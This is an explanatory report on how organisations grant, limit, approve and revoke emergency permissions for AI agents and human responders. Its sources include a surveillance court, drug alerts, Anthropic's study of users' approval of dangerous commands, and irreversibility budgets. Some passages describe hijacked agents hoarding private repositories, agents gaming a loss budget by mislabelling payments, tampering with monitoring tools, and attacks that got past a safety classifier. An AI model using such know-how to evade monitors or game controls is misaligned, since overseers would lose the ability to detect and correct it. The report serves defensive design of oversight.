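Microsoft recommends giving each agent a named human owner and ending extra permissions automatically when the task ends. If an old permission has no end date, the owner can switch it off at a quiet time, with someone ready to restore it, and delete it if nothing breaks over a full business cycle. Balash and colleagues suggest automatically removing apps' permissions after a period of disuse, which suits everyday access but not break-glass accounts.

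### Elastic least privilege

An October 2026 proposal by Parkinson and colleagues combines expiry with a running charge for extra permission. An AI agent always has a small baseline of permissions and can request more, within limits its owner has set in advance. Each extra permission is a lease, and stronger permissions have shorter leases. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, which is 1 for reading and 3 for writing, so a lease can last up to 60 minutes for reading but only 20 for writing.

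Each extra permission also reduces the agent's budget for every minute the agent holds it, whether or not the agent uses it. In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. If it runs out, the software that issues credentials withdraws all the extra permissions at once.

The price per minute is the total weight of the extra permissions multiplied by a risk factor. The factor depends on how many of three things the agent has: untrusted text, private data, and a way to send data out or change things. It is 1.5 for one and 3 for two. The system always refuses the third, and a separate rule requires it to count what the agent has already read in that session.

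Suppose the agent has to repair a public project whose code no longer builds. The agent already reads bug reports from strangers, so the factor starts at 1.5.

- For the first six minutes, it only reads the code to find the fault. This costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units.
- It then requests permission to write, which raises the factor to 3. Reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. A surcharge for making a second request so soon raises this to about 14, or 84 units for six minutes.
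- As soon as it has fixed the code, it gives up both permissions. The total is 93 units.

Parkinson and colleagues compare this with an agent that requests both permissions at the outset and keeps them for 20 minutes, which costs 240 units. The two agents differ both in when they request permissions and in when they give them back. To separate these effects, the middle row below applies the same prices to an agent that requests permissions early but gives them back when the work is done.

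| Plan | Time with write access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read first, request writing later, release both after 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 93 units |
| Request both at the outset, release both after 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 144 units |
| Request both at the outset, keep both for 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 240 units |

About two-thirds of the saving comes from returning permissions early. A designer could get much of the benefit without prices by ending the lease automatically when the task is finished.

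The budget also limits an agent that has taken instructions from an attacker. In another example, such an agent requests access to one private code repository after another. It gets eight before the budget is too low for a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight, more than 40 minutes before their leases would have ended. By then it could have copied everything in them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits how long an agent is exposed to sensitive material, not how much harm it can do. An attacker could also drain the budget to stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

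The parameters are illustrative, and the scheme is untested, so nobody yet knows whether agents would choose cheaper permissions when they see the prices. The surcharge could also be a problem in an emergency. A defender AI responding to an attack may make many requests within a few minutes, and the system would then charge it more, just as it would a hijacked agent.

### When access expires too early

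An expiry time can also cut off someone halfway through a repair. Shorter leases make this more likely because the holder has to renew them more often. Suppose an incident lasts six hours, each lease lasts 20 minutes, and a single approver answers each renewal request in time 95% of the time. The responder needs 17 renewals, so the chance of keeping access throughout is only 42% (0.95¹⁷). With 60-minute leases, which need five renewals, the chance is 77%. If either of two approvers can renew a 20-minute lease, and they miss requests independently, it is 96%.

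Web certificates pose a similar problem on a larger scale. Feisty Duck's *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* supports short lifetimes but says it is not yet clear whether very short ones cause more outages. Helme's *Shorter Certificates Are Coming* reports that one certificate issuer abstained from the vote on the 47-day limit, fearing that sites unable to automate renewals might give up encrypted connections altogether.

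Letting the holder renew the lease would avoid most interruptions. Forgotten access would still end, because an unused laptop would not request a renewal. But an intruder or a compromised AI agent would keep renewing, just as American presidents renew their own national emergencies. Someone other than the holder should decide whether to renew a dangerous permission.

In the firewall example, the responder's software could send a renewal request at 14:10, ten minutes before the token expires. The firewall's log, rather than the responder's own account, would show the approver which addresses the responder had blocked so far. She could renew the same permission, narrow it or let it end. If she did not answer within three minutes, the request would go to a second approver. Parkinson and colleagues have a similar step for requests that exceed an agent's budget. The owner can add credit that the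 agent may spend only on the approved permissions and that expires with their leases.

The organization needs to decide in advance what the responder loses if nobody answers. It helps if read access lasts longer than write access. At 14:20, the responder could no longer add blocks but could still watch the attack and tell the next approver what was happening. Existing blocks could stay until someone reviewed them, so the end of the grant would not let the attacker back in.

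## Keeping approval from becoming automatic

The approver who decides at 14:10 whether to renew the firewall grant may already have seen dozens of sound requests from the same responder, and may then start approving them without reading the log. The record of her decisions would look the same, so the organization needs a way to check whether she would still stop a bad request. Critics have suspected the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of rubber-stamping for decades, and the argument has mostly been about its approval rate.

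### How the surveillance court decides

Congress created the court in 1978 to rule on secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. The chief justice chooses its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts, and one of them is on duty in Washington each week. Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, described the usual procedure in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee:

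1. Government lawyers send the court a proposed application at least seven days before they want a ruling.
2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it against the law, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge.
3. The judge may be ready to approve it, or may want conditions, more information or a hearing. The staff tell the government which way the judge is leaning.
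4. The government files a final application, with or without changes, or drops the request.
5. The judge rules on the final version, and may shorten the surveillance or require reports on it.

In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance before the court has ruled, but must notify a judge at the time and apply within seven days.

The court normally hears only from the government. The target does not know about the application, so cannot point out a mistake in it. When Walton wrote, the law also gave the judges no way to invite an outsider to argue the other side.

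### Two ways of counting refusals

*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, by the privacy group EPIC, collects the court's yearly figures. Until 2015, these came from the Justice Department, which counted only final applications. A law passed that year made the courts publish their own figures, which also cover proposed applications that the government dropped after learning that the judge would refuse them. The table totals EPIC's figures under each method, leaving out 2015, and gives both counts for 2025.

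| Period and method | Applications | Modified | Denied in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2014, final applications | 36,712 | About 550 (1.5%) | 12 (0.03%) |
| 2016–2023, courts' count | 6,463 | 1,515 (23%) | 319 (4.9%) |
| 2025, courts' count | 257 | 82 (32%) | 18 (7%) |
| 2025, final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 (3%) | None in full |

The figures for 2025 come from a Department of Justice report to Congress (2026). The courts counted 157 applications granted as proposed, 82 modified, 15 denied in part and three denied in full. The department counted 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, none of which the government withdrew and all of which the court approved. The court's approval rate for the year was therefore 100% or 61%, depending on whether "approved" includes requests that the judges changed and whether the count includes requests that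 the government dropped.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does not count withdrawals separately. It records an application as denied if the government withdrew it, or never filed a final version, after the court warned that it would refuse. The department's figures for earlier years list some withdrawals, including eight in 2009.

### The rubber-stamp charge and the court's reply

In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance, critics pointed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval rate of more than 99% as evidence that it was a rubber stamp. Reginald Walton, the court's presiding judge, replied that the rate covered only final applications. By then, the government had often revised or dropped weak applications.

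The court then began to count the changes. Walton reported in October 2013 that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September involved substantive changes as a result of the court's questions or actions. He said it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The court collected these figures under unusual public scrutiny, but later figures suggest that those three months were not exceptional, since judges modified 23% of applications between 2016 and 2023. The later count is narrower, because it covers changes to the proposed orders and leaves out cases where the government only added facts to its application.

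The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the 2013 data were "practically useless" without knowing what kind of resistance the court was offering. His objection also applies to the later figures, because an order counts as modified whether the judge shortens the surveillance or only adds a reporting requirement, which may leave the surveillance itself unchanged.

Texas Public Radio (2013) suggested that the court's own account could also support the charge that it worked too closely with the government's lawyers, because its staff met them as often as two or three times a week. The staff probably use those meetings both to expose weak applications and to help the government write applications that will pass.

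Walton also pointed out that judges refused only five of 13,593 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, an even lower rate than the surveillance court's. This makes the surveillance court look less unusual, but it does not show that either kind of judge catches bad requests. Both rates would be low whether government lawyers submitted only sound requests or judges signed whatever they received.

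### Errors the judges could not see

In October 2016, the FBI obtained an order from the court to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court renewed it three times, and a different judge signed each of the four orders. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

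The FBI had not told the court that Page, with the CIA's approval, had given that agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It also left out that a main source for the reports it relied on had contradicted parts of them. An FBI lawyer altered an email to state that Page had not been a CIA source, and later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he found the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two orders had lacked a sufficient basis.

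Horowitz then checked whether the problem went beyond one politically sensitive case. FBI rules from 2001 required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. His office selected 29 applications concerning Americans from eight field offices. The FBI could not produce the file for four of them. In each of the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or did not adequately support, an average of about 20 per application.

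After reviewing all 29 applications, the government told the court that it had found 209 errors, four of which it considered material. But the audit compared statements only with the supporting files, so it could not find facts that agents had left out, which were the more serious problem in the Page case.

The judges had approved all of these applications, and the approval and modification rates showed no sign of a problem. A judge can recognize an application that is too weak to meet the legal standard as written, but he can't tell when it would be too weak if it included a fact the FBI kept out. The inspector general could find such facts because he had access to the FBI's records.

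### Reforms after the audits

According to the Federation of American Scientists' list of documents, the court ordered the government on 17 December 2019 to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate, and ordered further measures on 5 March 2020. The March order barred officials from preparing surveillance applications while they were under disciplinary or criminal review for their work on earlier ones. The FBI changed its forms to make agents look for facts that weakened their case. The Justice Department began checking some applications for omissions as well as unsupported statements.

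Congress had already partly addressed the one-sidedness. Since 2015, the court has had to appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus curiae, when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate. A 2024 law extended the duty to the yearly rules for surveillance of foreigners abroad, with an exception for undue delay. In 2024, the surveillance courts received 352 applications of all kinds, made seven such appointments and never used either exception. The 2024 law also required sworn statements to support the facts in an application.

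Applications for surveillance and searches fell from 1,142 in 2018 to 489 in 2020 and 257 in 2025. Agents may have become more careful about which cases to bring, but the decline began before the inspector general's reports, and the pandemic probably contributed. Only another audit of the underlying files could establish whether the remaining applications are more accurate.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

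A surveillance judge has days to consider an application, while a hospital doctor may have seconds to respond to a warning about a drug interaction or allergy. A 2006 research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

Many of these overrides are correct. If a patient has safely taken two drugs together for years, her doctor has good reason to dismiss a warning about the combination. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied more than 157,000 alerts at outpatient clinics and found that clinicians overrode 53% of them. Reviewers examined a sample of those overrides and judged about half appropriate. The override rate alone therefore could not show whether a doctor had ignored dangerous warnings or received many pointless ones.

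Pointless warnings also make people pay less attention to useful ones. In a 2017 study of reminders about care, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit.

Sorting alerts by severity seems to help. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared a hospital that ranked its drug interaction warnings in three tiers with one that showed them all alike. Clinicians accepted every warning in the most severe tier at the first hospital, compared with 34% of equally severe warnings at the second. But the first hospital's software required them to cancel one of the two drugs before continuing, so this result mostly reflects that requirement. The middle tier is a fairer test of attention, because clinicians at both hospitals could override those warnings. They accepted 29% at the hospital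 with tiers and 10% at the other, so they dismissed most of these warnings even with tiers.

### Anthropic's test with planted commands

Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, also affects users of AI agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and many have also written standing rules that prevent the prompts from appearing. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. They may pay more attention to plans because plans come up less often and are easier to understand than single commands. Users also reject safe plans that they don't like, so the two rates do not measure vigilance alone.

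To test vigilance, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. A classifier, a separate AI model that checks whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

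Testers caught 143 commands, 6 of which the classifier had allowed, so both caught the other 137. The classifier also caught 800 commands that a tester had approved, and 110 got past both.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the testers could block a command, together they would catch 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. If the testers' chance of catching a command didn't depend on whether the classifier caught it, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 that the classifier missed. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people to spot.

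Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The drop is still consistent with what happened to clinicians who received several reminders in one visit.

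Anthropic had a commercial interest in the study's result, and the setting was artificial. Testers were working on other people's code, and mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a real project. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was supposed to be obvious. An independent replication with people working on their own systems would be more convincing. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably outperform people facing a long series of routine prompts.

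Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence because another AI model graded the harm and users had chosen which mode to work in.

### What an approval rate leaves out

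Suppose approvers receive 1,000 requests and approve 970. The same 97% approval rate could come from very different approvers:

| Bad requests among the 1,000 | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

The approvers in the first row are perfect. Those in the second miss 85% of the bad requests, and those in the third refuse only good ones. In general, if b is the share of requests that are bad, d the share of bad requests that approvers refuse and f the share of good requests that they refuse, then

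approval rate = 1 − b × d − (1 − b) × f.

The approval rate depends on three unknown numbers, so we cannot use it alone to calculate d, the one that matters most for safety. Anthropic's figures illustrate this. If real users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and never refused a safe one, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all commands were dangerous (0.03 ÷ 0.136), which is hardly believable. Users were probably refusing mostly harmless commands that they did not want, so we can infer almost nothing from the refusals about how many dangerous commands got through.

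### Planting bad requests

An organization can measure d by adding requests it knows are bad and counting how many the approvers refuse. Airports do this with luggage scanners. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the operator that the weapon was not real.

The planted pictures may also keep operators alert. In a laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to find particular objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who rarely see a target become quicker to decide that there isn't one, and real attacks on an approval system are even rarer than the targets in that experiment.

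A planted request should resemble a real attack and arrive without warning. If approvers can recognize it by its odd wording, the test will measure only how well they recognize tests. Approving the request must have no effect, as in Anthropic's study. The person who plants it should not report to the approvers' manager, who has an interest in a good result. Approvers also need a quick way to confirm that a request is genuine, because otherwise someone who suspects a test might refuse a real request during an attack.

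A few planted requests give only a rough estimate of how often an approver refuses bad ones. If she refuses 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If ten approvers together refuse 120 of 200, their average rate is probably between 53% and 67%. A team that handles two real emergencies a year would have to do most of this testing in drills. It should also plant some sound requests, since an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score on the bad ones.

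Nobody can reasonably test a court by sending it false applications, but checking a random sample of real ones against the underlying evidence, as the inspector general did, has a similar purpose. The sample must also be a surprise. Before the reforms, FBI field offices learned in advance which applications the Justice Department would review, so they had time to put those files in order.

### Comparing the remedies

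The easiest remedy is to ask for approval less often, provided that someone decides carefully which requests can go through without it. Tiered drug alerts work this way, as does asking users to approve a plan instead of each command. An approver can also approve rules and leave others to apply them. For surveillance of foreigners outside the United States, the surveillance court once a year reviews the procedures for choosing targets, but it does not rule on each target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), estimates that there were 349,823 such targets in 2025. The court's eleven judges could not have examined each one carefully. Without approval of each target, however, abuse of a sound rule can come to light only in a later review.

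An opposing advocate's job is to find reasons to refuse a request. This suits large, slow decisions, such as whether to widen the limits of an emergency grant. The surveillance court's outside advisers mainly help with new legal questions, but the Page applications went wrong on ordinary facts. An advocate who had read only the applications would have missed the omissions too, so an advocate needs access to the evidence behind a request. In a fast emergency, one of the two approvers could act as the advocate and check the firewall's log for signs that the request is wrong.

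Organizations often require a reason for a request, but usually from the person making it. In the two Saudi hospitals described earlier, staff selected no reason for more than a third of the drug alerts they overrode. An approver's reason may be more useful if it must include something she could learn only by checking, such as how many of the listed addresses appear in the attack log. This takes a minute or so and gives later reviewers something to verify. It won't help for long if approvers can paste the same sentence every time.

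Rotation replaces a tired approver with a fresh one and makes it harder for a requester to cultivate a friendly one. It probably has only a modest effect on attention, since Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. A new approver also knows less about the case. Four judges in turn approved the surveillance of Page, and none was well placed to notice how the evidence had changed since the previous application. The 2024 law instead sends renewals back to the original judge where practicable. For a long incident, it may be best to rotate the person who approves routine requests and keep one person responsible for renewals.

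Automated screening had the best results in these studies, but those results depend heavily on how cautious the designer makes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version with two stages. The first stage stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted. A second, slower stage reconsidered whatever the first had stopped, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Per 10,000 harmless actions, that is 40 false alarms instead of 850. If people had to decide all 850, they might soon be clicking through them as they did before.

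The classifier sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. The surveillance court, by contrast, depends on the government's account of the facts. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to delete it permanently. Vague instructions are common in an emergency, so a similar classifier might approve too much just when mistakes would do the most harm.

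A screening system also needs planted tests, preferably written by people who did not build it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on Anthropic's classifier and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, including with attacks it had withheld. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. The improved version missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier one had caught, so an organization should repeat its old tests after every update.

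## Undoing what was gained during the grant

Even a careful approver will sometimes grant access to the wrong person or program. The organization can revoke the permission once it discovers the mistake, but the holder may keep abilities gained in the meantime. Suppose a responder has an administrator's account for ten minutes. He reads a file of patients' diagnoses, copies it to his own laptop and creates a second administrator account. When the grant ends, he loses the first account but still has the second, the copied file and whatever he remembers.

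A permission exists only in a system's rules, so the system's owner can remove it by changing them. But what the holder can do also depends on what he knows, what he owns and who relies on him. The owner can undo something he gained during the grant only if she can find it and it is within her control. For example, she can delete a second account he created, because it appears in the list of accounts, but she can't delete a copy of the data on his laptop, even if the logs show that he made it.

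### Gains that survive revocation

| Gain | Can the owner detect it? | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information read | Usually, if the system logs every read | No, she can only prevent it, though changing a password makes the old one useless |
| Copies made | Often inside her own systems, rarely outside them | Only the copies she can reach |
| Credentials or accounts created | Yes, by comparing accounts with an earlier list | Yes, if she finds them all |
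| Changes to logs | Only by comparing them with a copy held elsewhere | Only if that copy has the missing entries |
| Changes to the overseer's tools | By testing them or comparing them with a trusted version | Yes, but she may never learn what they failed to report |
| Money or computing power acquired | Often, from bank records and bills | Partly, if banks and suppliers cooperate |
| Dependence on the holder | Yes, by trying to work without the holder | Slowly, by training people or building a replacement |

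Changes to the overseer's tools are especially dangerous because they can hide the other gains. An intruder might add a computer to the list of machines that the monitoring software ignores. The security team's screens would then show nothing unusual, whatever that computer did. The team can check for this by causing a harmless event that should set off an alert and seeing whether it does.

A company can come to depend on an AI without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose a company lets a defender AI manage its firewall during an attack and leaves it in charge afterwards. A year later, the firewall has 4,000 rules that no employee understands, and the two specialists who used to run it have left. The company can still revoke the AI's permission in a second, but then nobody can run the firewall. If staff had run the firewall without the AI for one day each quarter, they would have exposed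 the problem while the specialists were still there.

### Recovering from a compromised administrator account

An intruder with an administrator's powers may have changed anything the account could reach, including the programs responders use to look for changes. Deleting suspicious accounts one by one is therefore unreliable. A thorough recovery goes roughly like this:

1. Responders disconnect the affected machines and save copies of their disks as evidence. They talk by phone, because the intruder may be reading company email.
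2. They estimate when the break-in began from records outside the affected system, such as log copies, the internet provider's traffic records and the paper register at the safe.
3. They build new machines from installation files that they have verified on a clean computer. They restore data from a backup made before the break-in, but not programs.
4. They replace every credential the intruder could have read and close all open sessions. This comes after rebuilding the sign-in system, because an intruder still inside the old one could steal the new credentials too.
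5. They compare accounts, permissions and firewall rules with records from before the break-in, and someone has to explain each difference.
6. They reconnect the machines in stages and watch for attempts to use the old credentials.

Some of the credentials to replace are never typed by anyone. In Microsoft's Active Directory, which handles sign-in on many company networks, the key of one built-in account protects the digital tickets that prove who has signed in. An intruder with that key can forge a ticket for anyone. Administrators have to change the key twice, because the system still accepts the previous key after the first change.

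Responders choose a backup based on when they think the break-in began. If they estimate 3 March but it began on 20 February, a backup from 1 March may bring back an account the intruder created. Restoring an older backup reduces this risk but loses more work.

Even after a good recovery, responders may never learn who has the data or whether they found every altered device. Outside records contain only the events that reached them, so a log with no sign of copying does not prove that nobody copied anything. It is safest to assume that the intruder knows everything the account could read.

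### Restrictions that outlast access

Under elastic least privilege, the scheme of leases and budgets for AI agents, an agent that has read private data and untrusted text may not publish anything for the rest of its session, even after it loses access to the data. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the hijacked agent collects private repositories until its budget runs out. The system refuses its request to publish while it still has access. About 15 minutes after the agent loses access, the system refuses a second request because the agent may still have the code in its context, the text it is working from. A system that checked only current permissions would allow the second request.

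The restriction ends only when the operator discards that context. An agent cannot escape it by requesting a new session, because sessions start only when the owner assigns a task. Any helper agents it starts inherit the restriction.

The rule works only if discarding the context also clears the agent's memory and caches. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could carry a secret into an unrestricted session. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot track data passed to someone outside it. The rule also has no good equivalent for a human responder, who cannot discard what she has read.

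Limits on time and budget cannot prevent a disclosure that takes seconds. If misuse of a permission would be irreversible, Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding the permission or requiring approval for each use.

### Ten minutes with a secret or with a server

Suppose a company is considering two ten-minute grants. One lets a responder read a 10-megabyte file of patients' diagnoses. The other lets her change or delete anything on a web server, which the company copies every hour to a backup system she cannot reach. The first grant is harder to undo, although the second looks more dangerous because reading a file changes nothing. The company can restore the server from the latest backup, but it cannot take back what she has read.

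Now suppose an attacker controls her laptop. Copying the file over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 0.8 seconds. Shortening the grant from ten minutes to one would still give the attacker 75 times as long as he needs. Nobody can make the diagnoses secret again, so the patients could suffer from the leak for the rest of their lives.

If the attacker wipes the web server instead, staff rebuild it and restore the last backup. The company loses up to an hour of changes and perhaps an afternoon of service.

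The comparison could change if the secret were a password that staff could replace within the hour, because the leak might then do little lasting damage. It could also change if the server could make payments, since restoring the server would not bring the money back. Write access also often brings read access, because someone who can change the server's programs can make them reveal the passwords they use. The company should therefore check what the server stores and connects to before treating write access as reversible.

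### A budget for irreversible losses

A company can approve each action separately and still suffer a larger total loss than it can withstand. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military AI agents, would limit the total irreversibility of an agent's actions. Each action gets an irreversibility score from 0 to 1, and once the scores add up to a budget set by the agent's commander, a human must authorize the agent again.

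*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) adapts the idea to groups of business agents and replaces the score with a price. Before an agent acts, separate software estimates how much of the loss would remain after refunds and repairs, and charges that amount to the group's shared budget. If the charge would exceed what is left in the budget, the software refuses the action or refers it to a person.

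In one simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000 at a company that could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert prompted all the agents to try to buy at once. The company could recover 75% of an order's value on average, but the software counted 52% of the value against the loss limit, a cautious figure that the actual loss would exceed only one time in 20.

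With only a separate check on each order, losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded it and averaged 0.48 times the limit. A circuit breaker that halted the agents once losses reached the limit did much worse when its information was late. With a delay of 50 time steps, losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the breaker reacted only to orders the agents had already placed.

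If the budget's prices are too low, losses can exceed its limit. At a charge of 52%, $250,000 covers orders worth about $481,000, on which the company would normally lose about $120,000. If it could recover only 25% of their value, it would lose about $361,000. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated such a fall in recovery during the burst of buying, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the budget still appeared sound. A real emergency could easily cause such a fall, since many buyers may try to cancel at once. Even when the software detected the fall and raised its prices after five of the burst's 50 time steps, losses exceeded the limit in 39% of runs.

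Agents could also cheat by labelling final payments as refundable, which led to excessive losses in 77% of runs. The design therefore has trusted software classify each action. The software charges the highest matching price for any action it does not recognize.

Some losses can't sensibly be given a price. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for separate budgets for money, data and other kinds of harm, but did not test them. A budget also lets an agent take any priced action if it has enough left to spend. That may be acceptable for purchases, but not for switching off the software that tracks the budget.

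### Whether defensive AI can prevent irreversible harm

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, preliminary paper, 22 August 2026) argues that defensive AI used for detection and response reduces losses that a firm can reverse, but cannot reduce losses that are both irreversible and systemic. Systemic losses strike many firms at once, for example because all the firms' agents run on the same AI model. According to the paper, only prevention reduces irreversible systemic losses, either by removing the dangerous action from the agents' reach or by making firms less dependent on one model. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

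The paper's argument starts with a single hypothetical agent that takes an irreversible action costing at least $50,000 in 0.59% of its sessions. Even if every other session is harmless, the average loss across the worst 1% of sessions is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or $29,500. The firm in the example tolerates an average of only $2,500. Better detection and recovery cannot bring the average down to that limit if neither affects the irreversible action.

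That condition is an assumption, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result weakens if a review can block some of these actions. In their simulation, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $148,000, so the review would have to block about 98% of the catastrophic actions to reduce that loss to $2,500. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test. At that rate, the average loss would still be about $16,000. On these figures, prevention is still necessary, but the figures are illustrative, and good review might be enough for a firm with rarer catastrophes or a higher tolerance.

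Nagaraj and Lee also assume that the irreversible action happens too fast for a monitor to interrupt. This is realistic for sending a password, but not for copying an AI model's weights through a connection the developer has deliberately slowed. A bank that holds large payments for a day can likewise cancel a fraudulent one. They would probably count such delays as prevention, since the organization has to build them in beforehand, but a delay helps only if a person or program detects the problem before the delay ends.

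Nagaraj and Lee also argue that detection can make irreversible harm worse, because an attacker with a fixed amount of effort will move to actions that monitors cannot see. In their example, heavy spending on detection raises the harm from such actions from 0.15 to 0.40 units. Their formula also implies that harm from detectable actions falls from 0.93 to almost zero, which reduces total harm from 1.08 to 0.40. Detection therefore leaves the firm worse off only if it considers irreversible harm more than about 3.7 times as bad as the same amount of reversible harm. Real attackers might also give up or put in more effort, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that they have no measured values for attackers' costs or abilities.

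In their model, it is even best to spend nothing on detection once attackers are capable enough. This goes too far, because responders need detection to know that a break-in has happened and what to rebuild. Their more useful advice is to also use defensive AI before an attack to find and remove dangerous permissions.

### Sorting actions into three groups

A designer can use these differences to decide which actions an emergency grant should allow. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of AI agents whose instructions change partway through a task, sorts actions by how hard they are to undo. Some leave nothing to undo, some can be reversed exactly, some can only be compensated for with extra effort, and some can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Putting actions that change nothing in the first group makes sense for changed instructions but not for security, because reading a secret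 may change nothing in the system and still be impossible to undo.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out that an action may be irreversible within one budget but reversible with a larger one. An organization should therefore decide in advance how much time and money it would spend to undo an action.

The designer should first identify actions that threaten oversight, then sort only the remaining actions by how hard they are to undo. Switching a log back on takes one command, for example, but nobody can review what happened while it was off, and the holder could use that time to stop anyone from switching it back on. Requiring approval for each use gives little protection against such actions, because a single mistaken approval could remove the checks on everything that follows.

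| Group | Test | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens oversight | It could stop people from noticing, refusing or reversing later actions | Editing the central log, deleting backups, creating administrator accounts, extending one's own lease | Keep it outside the envelope |
| Costly | Undoing it would exceed the set limit or be impossible, but people would stay in control | Reading patients' records, making a large payment, wiping a server that has no backup | Require approval each time |
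| Reversible | Staff can undo it within the set limit, without the holder's help | Blocking an outside address, quarantining a suspicious file | Allow it under a lease |

If the designer is unsure, the stricter rule is safer. Some costly actions could do so much harm that the organization should forbid them too. For actions whose losses can reasonably be given a monetary value, an irreversibility budget could also limit the total loss that approvers allow.

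Which group an action belongs to can depend on the circumstances. Blocking an address for ten minutes is easy to undo, but blocking a hospital's medicine supplier for a day may not be. Deleting a file is reversible only while a backup exists, so deleting backups belongs with the threats to oversight.

An emergency may still require actions outside the envelope. If the central log fills its disk and has to be stopped, one person can stop it using the break-glass account in the safe while a second person watches and writes down the time.

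## What AI systems have done with looser limits

Anthropic and OpenAI vet computer-security teams and relax their models' limits for those that pass, because the limits on the public versions also hinder defenders. An AI model that can find software flaws for the people who will fix them can also find them for attackers, so developers make the public versions of their strongest models refuse much of this work. In August 2026, many defenders were running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

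### Who gets more access

Anthropic offers its strongest models in two forms. Claude Fable, the public form, has safeguards that block most cyber work. The matching Claude Mythos models have looser safeguards, and only vetted customers can use them. From April 2026, a group of organizations that secure critical software had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for other security teams, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

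OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. The table combines the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with those that OpenAI describes.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Simulated attacks on systems whose owners agree |
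| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | The same for critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
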